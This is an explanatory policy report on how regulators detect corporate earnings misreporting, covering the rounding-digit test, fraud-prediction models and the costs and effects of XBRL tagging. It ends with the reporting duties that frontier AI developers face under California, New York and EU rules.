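Accrual models need a theory of how a normal business behaves, but a much simpler test uses a single digit. Suppose a company with 100 million shares earns $13.4 million, or 13.4 cents a share. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so it would report 13 cents. With another $100,000 of profit, it would have 13.5 cents and could report 14. A slightly more optimistic estimate of unpaid bills could supply that extra profit, and a change of less than 1 per cent would add a whole cent to a number that investors watch closely.

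Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022), in *Quadrophobia*, looked for signs that companies nudge their earnings per share upward so that they round up to the next cent. They calculated earnings per share more precisely than companies report them and examined the tenths-of-a-cent digit, such as the 4 in 13.4 cents. Ordinary business activity should not favor any digit in that place, so each should appear about 10 per cent of the time. If managers are nudging results from 13.4 to 13.5 cents to round up, fours should be scarce.

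An earlier version of the study covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies between 1980 and 2013, according to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker. The law firm Davis Polk's *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated* reports that when earnings per share were calculated to a tenth of a cent, the last digit was a four only 8.5 per cent of the time. An even spread of digits would give 10 per cent, and in a sample of that size, chance would normally move the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Twos and threes were also scarce, and the pattern did not appear in other financial measures. Among companies that analysts followed, the share of fours fell to 7.9 per cent, according to BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018).

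Losses offer a good test of this explanation. A company that loses 13.5 cents a share has to report a loss of 14 cents, so its managers would prefer a loss of 13.4 cents, which rounds to 13. The study's *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* shows that the pattern reverses for losses, with the digits one to four too common and five to nine too rare. The appendix also links the missing fours to accruals on short-term items such as receivables and inventory. It reports no link to real changes in the business, such as cuts in research spending, which would be hard to arrange in the short time between calculating and announcing the results.

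A missing four is very weak evidence about any one company. An honest company has a 90 per cent chance of not reporting a four in a given quarter, and so a 66 per cent chance (0.9^4) of reporting none in four quarters in a row. The chance is still 35 per cent over ten quarters, and it falls to about 1.5 per cent only after 40 profitable quarters, which take at least ten years.

The researchers nevertheless found that a company's history has some predictive value. They gave a company a score of one if it had no fours in a set number of past profitable quarters, and zero otherwise. Companies with no fours in ten quarters produced a four 7.9 per cent of the time in the next one, compared with 9.0 per cent for the others. (These figures leave out the final quarter of each year.) The score also predicted accounting trouble that began within the next five years. The study's regression coefficients,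 when turned into probabilities, give roughly these results for a history of four quarters:

| Later event | At least one four | No fours |
|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action over accounting | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Restatement (a correction of published accounts) | 15.6% | 16.4% |

The researchers had more than 400,000 observations for each event, so they could be confident that these differences were not due to chance. But the differences are small, and nearly all the companies without fours faced no enforcement action. The score also predicted class action lawsuits by investors. It still predicted enforcement actions when the researchers controlled for discretionary accruals and many other measures, so it adds some information to them. The result for restatements was less robust. In the ten-quarter version, it lost statistical significance when the researchers added a measure of how fast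 companies sell their stock, which also reduced the sample.

As with accruals, rounding up may itself be legal. *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009), the first version of the study, suggested that even companies that round up by proper means are more likely to have other accounting problems. SEC enforcement officials took the idea seriously enough to question at least ten companies by 2018, according to BloombergQuint.

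None of this depended on XBRL. The sample begins in 1980, almost thirty years before the SEC required tags, and the researchers calculated earnings per share from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, as Advisor Perspectives' *Quadrophobia* (2010) explains. Tagged filings could supply the same inputs for free, but only if companies report them precisely enough. If a company with 100 million shares rounds its profit to the nearest million dollars, its calculated earnings per share will always be a whole number of cents, so the digit the test uses will always be zero, however well the company tags its report.

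## How often do such screens catch misreporting?

Most companies flagged by even a good fraud screen are honest, because serious misreporting is rare. A modest error rate across thousands of honest companies produces more flags than catching most of a few dozen dishonest ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The rates in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 6,000 companies file annual reports and that 1 per cent of them, or 60, misreport their results. A screen flags 70 per cent of the companies that misreport and 10 per cent of those that don't:

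| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Honest | 594 | 5,346 | 5,940 |
| All companies | 636 | 5,364 | 6,000 |

Only 42 of the 636 flagged companies, or 6.6 per cent, misreported. A flag therefore does not prove that a company misreported, and a regulator that treated it as proof would be wrong about 14 times for every time it was right. The screen is still useful for setting priorities. If staff have time to examine 100 companies closely, they can expect to find one misreporter by choosing at random and six or seven by choosing from the flagged list. They will miss the 18 misreporters that the screen did not flag, unless a tip or a routine review leads to them.

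Reducing false alarms would raise the guilty share of the list more than catching the remaining misreporters would. If the screen flagged all 60 guilty companies and still flagged 10 per cent of the honest ones, that share would rise only to 9.2 per cent. If it flagged the same 42 guilty companies but only 1 per cent of the honest ones, the share would be about 41 per cent.

### Tests on past cases

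To see how real screens perform, researchers run them on old accounts and compare the flags with the companies that the SEC later punished. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, examined 2,190 enforcement releases that the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005, and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. They then built a formula, the F-score, whose basic version uses seven items from a company's financial statements:

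- total accruals, broadly defined
- the change in receivables
- the change in inventory
- the share of assets that are neither cash nor property, plant and equipment
- the change in cash sales
- the change in return on assets
- whether the company issued shares or debt

A regression uses these items to estimate the probability of misstatement, and the F-score is that probability divided by the average for all companies. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an estimated probability of 1.02 per cent based on its accounts for 2000. The average was 0.37 per cent, so Enron's F-score was 2.76. That put it well inside the riskiest fifth of companies, but the formula still implied a 99 per cent chance that it would not turn out to be a case of misstatement.

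The researchers applied the formula to 133,461 annual accounts from 1979 to 2002, of which 494 were misstated:

| Cut-off | Misstated accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Flags per misstated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score of at least 1.00 | 339 (69%) | 48,282 (36%) | 143 |
| Highest fifth of F-scores | 252 (51%) | 26,440 (20%) | 106 |

Someone picking accounts at random would have needed to check about 270 to find one misstated. The lower cut-off nearly halved that number, which is an improvement but still far from detection. The result also somewhat overstates how well the formula works, because the researchers counted these hits in the same data they had used to fit it. They report that further tests confirmed the formula's predictive ability over time.

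The formula still flagged about two-thirds of the misstated accounts and 36 per cent of the others when the researchers added data on leases and changes in the number of employees, and then on share returns. The samples were smaller because some companies lacked the extra data. The study also tested discretionary accruals, the unexplained part of a company's non-cash earnings. Estimates from the modified Jones model were worse at identifying misstatements than plain accruals were, apparently because the adjustments for industry and performance introduced errors.

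### The machine-learning dispute

In 2020 Yang Bao and four co-authors reported better results from machine learning. Their model, described in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), used 28 raw figures from financial statements, such as total assets and inventories, instead of ratios that experts had chosen, and combined the predictions of many simpler models. Because fraud is rare, a program could be right more than 99 per cent of the time by calling every company honest, so the researchers included only a random selection of the honest companies in the training data.

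The researchers tested the model on accounts from 2003 to 2008, using only earlier years for training. When comparing a randomly chosen fraudulent company with a randomly chosen honest one, the model gave the fraudulent company the higher score 72.5 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the better of two older models and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also looked at the 1 per cent of companies with the highest scores each year, since a regulator can investigate only a few. The new model found 16 cases in that group and the older one found nine.

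Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the published program and traced much of this advantage to frauds that lasted several years. Delphi Corporation, for example, misreported from 2000 to 2004. A model trained on Delphi's 2000 and 2001 accounts, labelled as fraud, may flag the 2003 accounts simply because they resemble the earlier ones. A regulator using the model in 2003 would not have had those labels, because the SEC did not act until 2006.

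Bao and his co-authors had tried to prevent this. Their program matched years by case number and, when a case appeared in both the training and the test years, relabelled its training years as honest. But 17 of the 413 cases had two numbers because missing data had left a gap in the middle. The program treated each of these as two unrelated frauds and left the early labels in place. Ten of the model's 16 successes came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found nine cases, or 2.5 per cent of the companies it flagged, compared with a published figure of 2.63 per cent for the older model.

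Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that they had re-examined the issue and found no evidence that it changed their conclusions. Walker answered in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that they still hadn't justified the second set of numbers. In September 2022, Bao and colleagues published a correction acknowledging "an overstatement of model performance metrics", as quoted by Klein (2023) in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*. Klein, who edits the journal that ran Walker's critique, complains that the *Journal of Accounting Research* closed an inquiry without explaining how the error arose.

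Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, reports corrected figures of ten cases among the new model's highest-scoring 1 per cent and eight among the older model's. Walker counted eight for each. Out of roughly 350 flags in six years, a difference of two cases or none is too small to show which model is better. In pairwise comparisons, however, the new model kept almost all of its lead, with a corrected score of 72.3 per cent. The two measures can give different results because the pairwise score counts every company in the ranking, including thousands in the middle that no regulator would have time to investigate.

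False alarms also matter more to some users than to others. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2021) compares seven models and finds that even the best raise more than 100 false alarms for each real case, which makes all seven too expensive for auditors. Several are still worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations and whose mistaken suspicions cost a company relatively little market value. Investors gain from only two, the F-score with a strict cut-off and the older M-Score. Daniel Beneish, a co-author of the study, invented the M-Score, according to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches. Newer models found nearly twice as many frauds as the M-Score did, but with far more false alarms.

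### Fraud that nobody caught

All of these tests count a company as fraudulent only if it was caught, so a flagged company that misreported and got away with it counts as a false alarm. If 60 of the 594 supposedly honest companies on the flagged list in the illustration above had misreported without being found out, the true share of misreporters on the list would be 16 per cent instead of 6.6 per cent. The tests could also overstate a screen's accuracy, because a screen trained on clumsy frauds may miss skilful ones. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test how well their model predicts misstatements that the SEC never caught.

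The SEC has a limited budget and prefers strong evidence, so it often acts against companies that have already corrected their accounts, or that journalists, analysts or whistleblowers have exposed. A model trained on those cases learns partly what misreporting looks like and partly what attracts the SEC. Back-tests are therefore a poor guide to what screening adds, because a model may score well by flagging companies that whistleblowers had already exposed.

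Changes in enforcement can also look like changes in accuracy. In the published results that Walker examined, the machine-learning model found eight cases in 2003, four in 2004, two in 2005, one each in 2006 and 2007, and none in 2008. The model may have become less accurate as accounting practices changed. But cases often take years to bring, and the SEC reduced its enforcement of accounting fraud from around 2009, as Bao and his co-authors noted when they ended their sample in 2008. Some of the model's later "false alarms" may have been frauds that the SEC did not pursue.

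Even a notorious fraud can be missing from the labels, so a model that flags it could be scored as wrong. Gow says it is unclear whether the SEC ever issued one of these releases against Enron itself. The only Enron-related release in the machine-learning sample concerned Citigroup, which had helped Enron disguise borrowing as cash from its operations.

A regulator of AI developers would start with an even larger gap, because it would have almost no proven cases of misreporting to train a model on.

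### The Earnings Per Share Initiative

The clearest public examples of screening that led to penalties come from the SEC's Earnings Per Share Initiative. SEC (2020) describes it as using "risk-based data analytics" to look for accounting and disclosure violations, including earnings management. By February 2023 the SEC had settled with five companies, which agreed to pay $24.5 million in total:

| Company | Charged | Penalty | What the SEC found |
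|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | September 2020 | $5m | Unsupported adjustments in 2015 and 2016, often when internal forecasts fell short of analysts' estimates |
| Fulton Financial | September 2020 | $1.5m | An allowance that contradicted the company's stated method, reversed in 2017 to add a cent a share in a weak quarter |
| Healthcare Services Group | August 2021 | $6m | Late recording of losses from legal settlements in 2014 and 2015 |
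| Rollins | April 2022 | $8m | Unsupported cuts to reserves in one quarter of 2016 and one of 2017 |
| Gentex | February 2023 | $4m | Changes to bonus accruals between 2015 and 2018 without proper analysis or records |

The SEC credits the initiative with starting these cases, rather than just assisting them. It announced that the first two resulted from investigations the initiative had generated. In the Healthcare Services Group case, the head of enforcement said that the initiative had uncovered the violations (SEC, 2021). For Gentex, the agency says only that the charges arose from the initiative (SEC, 2023).

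The SEC has not published the test it used to pick out these companies. Lawyers writing in Law360's *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* inferred a pattern from the first three cases: earnings that matched or just beat analysts' forecasts for several quarters and then fell sharply. Healthcare Services Group, for instance, stayed close to the forecasts for four quarters and then missed by 100 per cent. The pattern fits Fulton less well, since the SEC's complaint was that Fulton held back a cent of earnings and used it when it needed one. The lawyers also mention that the scarcity of fours in earnings per share may have inspired the test. The Rollins case supports that idea, because the company reduced its reserves by enough to round its earnings up, according to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022).

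The SEC brought charges under the initiative three to six years after the last of the quarters in question. It has not disclosed when the software first flagged each company. Because investigations take time, the flags may have come much earlier than the charges, but investors learned nothing from them in the meantime.

### Cases linked to machine-readable data

The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress attributes much less to tagged filings. It lists five enforcement actions, none from the Earnings Per Share Initiative, although the initiative's Gentex case dates from the same year as the earliest action listed. The initiative's cases may be absent because it needs analysts' forecasts, which companies do not include in their financial statements.

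The earliest action, in August 2023, was against the Colombian group Grupo Aval and a related financial company. The SEC states only that enforcement staff analyzed machine-readable data during the investigation. The other four were the October 2024 cybersecurity cases against Avaya, Check Point, Mimecast and Unisys, and the report gives no more detail about those.

Congress had asked for a summary of actions that "result from" the use of machine-readable data. Using data in an investigation is a weaker connection, because staff might use tagged filings to check a detail after learning from a tip where to look. The SEC claims that without the data the violations would have been much harder to detect and pursue at reasonable cost or speed. That may be true, but the report gives no example of something staff found in the tags and would otherwise have missed.

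The SEC can also struggle to prove a case that it finds through data. In October 2012 it sued Yorkville Advisors, a hedge fund manager, for overstating the value of its investments. The suit came from an inquiry that searched for funds with abnormal returns. In 2018 a federal judge rejected much of the case before trial. Abnormal returns can give investigators a reason to ask how a fund values its assets, but they do not establish that the manager deceived investors, which the SEC has to show in court.

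### Measuring what a screen adds

The SEC already learns of misreporting from tips and whistleblowers, so a screen adds something only if it leads staff to a case they would otherwise have missed or found later. The five settlements suggest that this can happen, but they don't show how often. The SEC has not published how many companies the initiative flagged, how many it investigated and cleared, or whether it had also received tips about the five that settled.

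The SEC may not have the information to answer a similar question about its routine reviews. If the extra reviews that staff choose because of risk uncovered serious problems more often than the required ones, that would be some evidence that staff choose well. But a 2025 audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General found that most industry offices did not consistently record their reasons for extra reviews. Nearly 30 per cent of the employees who answered a survey said that staff did not record these reasons, or that they did not know whether staff did. Staff had also documented what the review would cover in only about 40 per cent of a sample of 43 annual report reviews. The audit did not measure how much misreporting the reviews found.

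A useful record would contain, for each company:

- its score and the date, saved before anyone investigates
- the date of any tip, press report or correction about the same problem
- the reason that staff opened a review or decided against one
- the result, including reviews that found nothing
- the hours that staff spent

Suppose accountants review 300 flagged companies and 300 chosen at random from those without a flag. They find serious problems at 18 of the flagged companies and three of the others, so in this invented example the problems are six times as common among flagged companies. But if the SEC already had tips about 11 of the 18, the screen gave it early warning of only seven. Staff could then compare the cost of 300 reviews with the value of finding those seven early.

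Accountants may search harder if they know software has flagged a company, so they should do these reviews without seeing the score. Comparing flagged and unflagged companies need not add much work, because staff must review every company at least once every three years anyway.

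## Did tagging improve financial reporting, and what did it cost?

The SEC phased in tagging by company size, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Companies with at least $5 billion in publicly traded shares had to begin in 2009, other large companies above $700 million in 2010, and the rest in 2011, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016). For two years, some companies filed tagged reports while others did not, and many studies compare the two groups. The studies' results conflict, partly because they measure different things and partly because the early data contained many mistakes.

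### Comparing early and late starters

Several of the studies look at the bid-ask spread. If a dealer offers to buy a company's shares at $19.98 and sell them at $20.02, the spread is four cents. It covers her costs, including the risk of trading with someone who knows more than she does. If she suspects that some investors have spotted something in a new annual report that she missed, she widens the spread to protect herself, which makes the shares more expensive for everyone to trade.

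With invented figures, a study of spreads around annual reports might find this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that began tagging | 4.0 cents | 4.6 cents | +0.6 |
| Companies not yet tagging | 7.0 cents | 7.2 cents | +0.2 |

Spreads widened by 0.2 cents at the companies without tags because of something other than tagging. If the same thing had an equal effect at the tagging companies, tagging accounts for the remaining 0.4 cents of the increase there. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

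The assumption that other events affected both groups equally is a problem because the SEC chose the first companies by size. In Blankespoor's *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012), the first companies to tag their footnotes in detail had publicly traded shares worth $18.9 billion on average, against $1 billion for the comparison group. The phase-in also began just after the 2008 financial crisis. If large companies recovered faster than small ones, the difference would look like an effect of tagging. Researchers try to deal with this by matching similar companies, leaving out the crisis years, or checking that no effect appears where tags could not have caused one.

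The comparison group also disappeared once the last companies began tagging. The design therefore works best for the first year or two, when tag quality was lowest and few investors had software to read the tags. Tagging may also have had some effect on the companies without tags, since investors could already compare them with tagged competitors.

### Which investors gained

The SEC hoped that free, searchable data would help small investors catch up with large ones, but at first it seems to have done the opposite. *The Impact of XBRL Adoption on the Information Environment*, a study of Japan, cites early American evidence from Elizabeth Blankespoor and her co-authors that bid-ask spreads around annual reports widened and trading volume fell at companies that had started tagging. In the version that Blankespoor, Miller and White published in 2014, small trades fell the most. They suggest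 that large investors had the staff and software to use the new data, which gave other investors more reason to fear trading against them. They also found signs that the effect faded in later years.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, left individual investors out and compared professional ones. Their data came from a consulting firm that tracks the trades of 982 institutions, such as fund managers, and covers about a tenth of all institutional trading. They classed the quarter of institutions with the highest trading volume as large and the rest as small. Then they looked at trades around annual reports between 2007 and 2010, using three measures:

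- how much an institution's trading in a company's shares rose when the report came out
- what share of its trading over seven days took place in the first three
- whether its trading rose above normal at all

After a company started tagging, small institutions' response to its annual reports increased more than large institutions' did on all three measures. Small institutions also improved more at picking shares, judged by whether prices rose after they bought and fell after they sold.

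The study's checks are its most persuasive part. Companies usually announce their annual earnings, without tags, before they file the full report. The researchers found no similar change around those announcements, or among institutions that rarely trade. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 made little difference to the results on trading. But only 13 of the 949 companies in the sample had adopted tagging in 2009, and 286 of 843 in 2010. The researchers found the same pattern when they extended the study to 2012, although they had to use the size of an institution's broker as a stand-in for the institution's own size.

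These results are consistent with the wider spreads. A small fund with a few analysts can buy or write software to read tagged reports, while someone trading from home probably won't. Tagging may have helped small professional investors catch up with large ones and left amateurs further behind both.

Studies of share prices mostly favor tagging. Dong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Does Information-Processing Cost Affect Firm-Specific Information Acquisition?*, found that the shares of tagging companies moved less in step with the rest of the market. This would happen if investors were learning more about each company, though random price movements can have the same effect. Huang, Shan and Yang (2021), in *Information processing costs and stock price informativeness*, also found that prices reflected more information, especially at younger companies with a short public record.

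Japan's regulator made about 5,000 listed companies start tagging their financial reports at the same time in 2008. The Japanese study found narrower spreads and less volatile prices around annual reports afterwards. But with every company tagging, it had no comparison group, and the change coincided with the financial crisis. The study's argument is that a crisis should increase uncertainty, so the improvement must have come from something else. This is reasonable for the months when the crisis was getting worse, but as it passed, markets would have calmed down even without tagging.

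The results for the later switch to Inline XBRL are more favorable. Share prices often keep drifting in the same direction for weeks after a report because some investors are slow to work out what it means. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, the switch reduced this drift by 3.5 to 5 per cent over the 90 days after an annual report. Spreads narrowed, and more individual investors opened the reports. The study compares Inline XBRL with the older XBRL format, so it measures the benefit of a better format, not of tagging itself. The largest companies switched in June 2019, so their first year included the start of the pandemic.

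In *Does XBRL help improve data processing efficiency?*, Rao and Guo (2021) measured how long the Compustat database took to finish entering each annual report. They found that tagging did not significantly change this time, either in a sample of 61,898 observations or in a smaller one of 564 that was closer to an experiment. Compustat may have kept checking and adjusting figures by hand regardless of format, so other users could still have saved time. Even so, the study is one of the few direct tests of the SEC's claim that tagging makes data quicker to process.

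Cho, Huang and Yang (2025), in *XBRL-formatted financial reporting and the feedback effect of price*, conclude that tagging can reduce what managers learn from their company's share price and make companies less efficient. Managers sometimes learn from the price, for example when it falls after they announce a new factory. If tagging leads investors to spend more of their time on the company's published figures, which managers already know, managers may learn less from the price.

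The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress states in its main text that machine-readable reports have reduced the information gap between companies and investors and weakened the advantage of insiders. It cites the 2014 result on wider spreads only in a footnote, after the words "but see".

### Whether companies changed their behavior

Tagging might also improve reports before anyone analyzes them, if companies expect closer scrutiny. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (2019) tests this with discretionary accruals, the unexplained part of non-cash earnings. Both positive and negative accruals moved significantly closer to zero after companies started tagging. The study compares each company's quarters with and without tags, and also uses the phase-in of tagging for a difference-in-differences test.

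The fall was associated with standard tags but not with custom tags. This fits the idea that scrutiny caused the fall, because figures with custom tags are hard to compare. But companies that need many custom tags may be more complicated, and the accruals model is least reliable for unusual companies. The economy was also recovering, which could have made accruals more normal even if companies were reporting no more honestly.

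If the effect is real, testing a fraud screen on past cases understates its value. Such tests count the misreporting that the screen would have caught but leave out the misreporting that companies decided against because they expected someone to look.

Companies also published more numbers. In a 2012 working paper, Blankespoor counted the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports, where companies give details such as the interest rate and due date of each loan. When the largest companies had to tag every number in their footnotes, they added about 135 numbers on average, or 7 per cent, although the rules did not require them to disclose anything new. The increase was greater at companies whose business was harder to understand, and smaller at those that professional investors already watched closely. The effect was weaker but remained when she compared only companies of more similar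 size.

In the published version, *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2019), Blankespoor compared the companies with matched ones, used two other methods as well, and still found an increase in footnote disclosure. She also examined which kinds of footnote grew and concluded that companies were responding to both regulators and other readers.

More numbers are not always more informative, as she acknowledges, and they can make a report harder to follow. *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* found that the prose in the first adopters' annual reports became harder to read after the mandate, mainly at companies that disclosed more figures and at the smaller ones among them. An AI regulator should take this seriously, because much of what matters in a safety report is explanation. If developers put their effort into filling in fields, their explanations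 of why a test is adequate could get worse.

### Comparable layout, comparable figures

One of the main purposes of tagging was to make companies easier to compare, but two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether it did. *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that financial statements became less comparable in the first years after the mandate, and that companies that used more custom tags were less comparable than others. *Impact of XBRL on Financial Statement Structural Comparability* (Yang, Liu and Zhu, 2016) found a significant and consistent improvement in comparability.

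The word "structural" probably explains much of the disagreement. Two shops may both report "selling, general and administrative expense" in the same place and with the same tag, even though one includes the cost of delivering goods to customers and the other counts delivery as part of the cost of the goods. Their statements have the same structure, but anyone who compares the two figures will draw the wrong conclusion about which shop is better run.

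Dhole and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Comparability fell for selling, general and administrative expense, where companies have a lot of discretion, but did not change for depreciation, where they have less. Custom tags may partly explain why tagging, oddly, reduced comparability instead of leaving it unchanged, since a company that once fitted an item into a familiar line could now give it its own label.

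The success rate on a test in an AI safety report depends heavily on the developer's own choices, so it is closer to administrative expense than to depreciation.

### Errors and unnecessary tags

The early tags were poor. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite two counts by Roger Debreceny and his co-authors. The first covered every tagged filing up to September 2009 and found errors in about a quarter of them, with an average of seven errors per filing. The second examined a sample of the custom tags that companies created between April 2009 and June 2010 and found that 40 per cent were unnecessary because the official taxonomy already had an equivalent.

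Even seven errors in a report with hundreds of tagged figures can affect comparisons between companies. If 2 per cent of tagged values are wrong, a comparison of one item across ten companies has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^10) of including at least one wrong value.

In January 2013, researchers at Columbia University who had been early supporters of tagged data warned that the tagging project might fail. Columbia Business School's *SEC–Mandated XBRL Data at Risk of Being Irrelevant to Investors and Analysts* (2013) summarizes their complaints about unreliable data, a complicated and unstable taxonomy, and a lack of tools that fitted the way analysts already worked. In a Columbia survey from the same period, only 8 per cent of the 26 analysts and investors, or about two people, used the data.

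The researchers thought errors and unnecessary custom tags had to fall sharply. They suggested more enforcement by regulators, mandatory audits of the tags, or a requirement that filings pass the checks XBRL US had developed. They also told companies to work on improving their data instead of trying to get rid of the rule.

Some of this has happened. Companies can now use XBRL US's free rules, and with Inline XBRL they no longer file a separate tagged copy. SEC staff have written to individual companies about their tags and published analyses of data quality and custom tags. In September 2023, they published a sample letter showing the kinds of comments a company might receive about its XBRL. A sample letter lets staff influence thousands of filers with little work, but it has no legal force, and a company can ignore it until staff write to that company directly.

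Independent checking has improved less. *Does XBRL disclosure management solution influence earnings release efficiency and earnings management?* mentions limited assurance over tagged reports as a continuing concern, meaning that outside accountants do little to confirm that the tags are right. Scale errors also remain common.

US bank regulators were stricter than the SEC. When they moved banks' quarterly reports to XBRL in 2005, they required banks to run validation checks before submitting. Their task was also easier, because banks fill in a standard form and rarely need to create their own items. A safety report with a fixed list of fields would resemble the bank form more than a company's annual accounts. If 12 AI developers each filled in 40 fields, a 2 per cent error rate would produce about ten wrong values out of 480, and one person could query them all by email.

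Custom tags may become less harmful as people get used to them. *The Impact of Extensions in XBRL Disclosure on Financial Information Environment*, a dissertation, found that they made companies harder to understand early in the mandate but had a positive effect later. Perhaps companies learned to create them only when they had something unusual to report. An AI regulator will probably need custom fields too, since developers keep inventing new tests, but it could review new ones each year and make the useful ones standard.

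The data also remained in use. The CFA Institute, which advocates structured data, rejects the claim that nobody uses it. Staff at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which maintains the taxonomy, have used the data in more than 200 research projects. Download counts are weaker evidence than they first appear. The SEC counted more than 2.6 million downloads of one group of datasets between August 2022 and February 2026, but those datasets contain the shareholdings of large investment managers, who report them in a simpler format than XBRL. Such counts can also include repeated automated downloads of the same file.

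### What filers pay

The two best-known surveys of tagging costs, both from 2018, seem to give very different figures. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) surveyed 1,032 smaller companies and found a median of $2,500 a year for those that paid an outside firm to do all the work. Nasdaq reported a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report, based on 139 companies. Three quarterly reports would cost $22,500 at that rate, nine times the AICPA's figure for a year.

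Most of the gap probably reflects who answered. Companies in the Nasdaq survey were often larger, with longer and more complicated accounts and more items to tag. The SEC's own description of the market, from 2023, has room for both results:

| Estimate | Who it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AICPA survey, 2018 | Smaller companies that outsource everything | $2,500 a year (median) |
| Nasdaq survey, 2018 | 139 companies, mostly listed on Nasdaq | $7,500 per quarterly report (median) |
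| SEC, 2023 | Smaller filers | $1,500 to $5,000 a year |
| SEC, 2023 | Larger filers | $5,000 to $30,000 a year |

The surveys also came from organizations with different interests. A related study by the AICPA and XBRL US found that costs for small companies fell by 45 per cent between 2014 and 2017. XBRL US promotes tagging, so it benefits from evidence that costs are low and falling. Nasdaq sent its figures to the SEC during a consultation on quarterly reporting, and the companies that pay to list on its exchange would like fewer obligations. These interests don't make the figures wrong. A fall in cost is plausible because filers can reuse most of last year's tags and service firms get faster with practice.

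Both surveys predate Inline XBRL and the SEC's requirement to tag the cover page and several other parts of the report, so they do not show what a company pays today.

The SEC also estimates that a company's own employees spend an average of 53 hours tagging each filing. XBRL US, which advocates tagging, surveyed 26 companies in 2025 and put the figure at about 22 hours. The SEC kept its estimate, partly because the survey might not represent the average filer. That is a fair objection to a small sample collected by an advocate, but the SEC's figure is also an estimate. If 5,976 companies each file four reports a year, the total is about 1.27 million hours using the SEC's figure and about 526,000 using XBRL US's.

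The SEC estimated in 2018 that a company would spend an average of $6,175 per filing on outside help, in addition to staff time. Four filings would cost $24,700, which is close to the top of the range the SEC later gave for large companies and about ten times the median for small ones. A few companies with very high costs can pull an average well above what most filers pay, but the SEC's estimates still don't fit together very well. Critics and supporters of tagging could therefore both cite official figures.

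Companies may recover a little of the cost through faster audits. *The Effect of the SEC's XBRL Mandate on Audit Report Lags*, which covers companies in the S&P 1500 share index, found that auditors finished their reports 0.21 to 1.93 days sooner after the mandate, depending on the method, with the improvement mainly at companies with strong internal controls. Investors seem to have expected larger benefits. *What do the markets say?* found that US share prices rose, relative to what foreign market movements would have predicted, on news that brought the mandate closer.

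The SEC also has to pay to develop and update taxonomies, adapt its filing system, and build databases and tools, though its report to Congress does not estimate the cost of this work. Such costs depend much more on the number and novelty of the items than on the number of filers. If designing a set of fields and the software to receive them cost $3 million, that would be about $500 per company for 5,976 companies, but $250,000 per developer for 12 AI developers.

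The developers' own tagging bills would hardly matter by comparison. Even $30,000 a year is 0.006 per cent of $500 million, the revenue above which California places extra duties on a developer. Agreeing on what the fields mean would be the greater burden, and it would take up the time of the same small group of specialists who run the safety tests.

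## What must frontier AI developers report today, and in what form?

Frontier developers already have to report much about the dangers of their models, but nearly all of it is free text. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Since August 2025, the European Union has expected signatories of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three list subjects that a developer must cover, but none requires safety results in a machine-readable format.

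| | Documents about frameworks and models | Other reports to the authorities | Defined fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, both public | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Four items in an incident report |
| New York | Almost the same as California | The same, plus registration | Four items in an incident report; registration details |
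| EU Code | Safety framework and a Model Report, both for the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | A Model Documentation Form |

### Ten subjects and no template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and to follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

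The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but can choose the approach and the wording. One developer could set its threshold for hacking at a 50 per cent success rate on a particular test. Another could set it at the point where its own experts judge that the model would seriously help a criminal. Both would have covered the subject, but software could not determine which threshold was stricter.

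A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model:

| Item | Who must report it | Would it fit a simple field? |
|---|---|---|
| Website and a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Release date | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Languages and types of output | All frontier developers | Yes, from a list |
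| Intended uses and general restrictions | All frontier developers | Partly |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Only if developers agree on tests and units |
| How far outside evaluators were involved | Large developers | Partly |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | Rarely |

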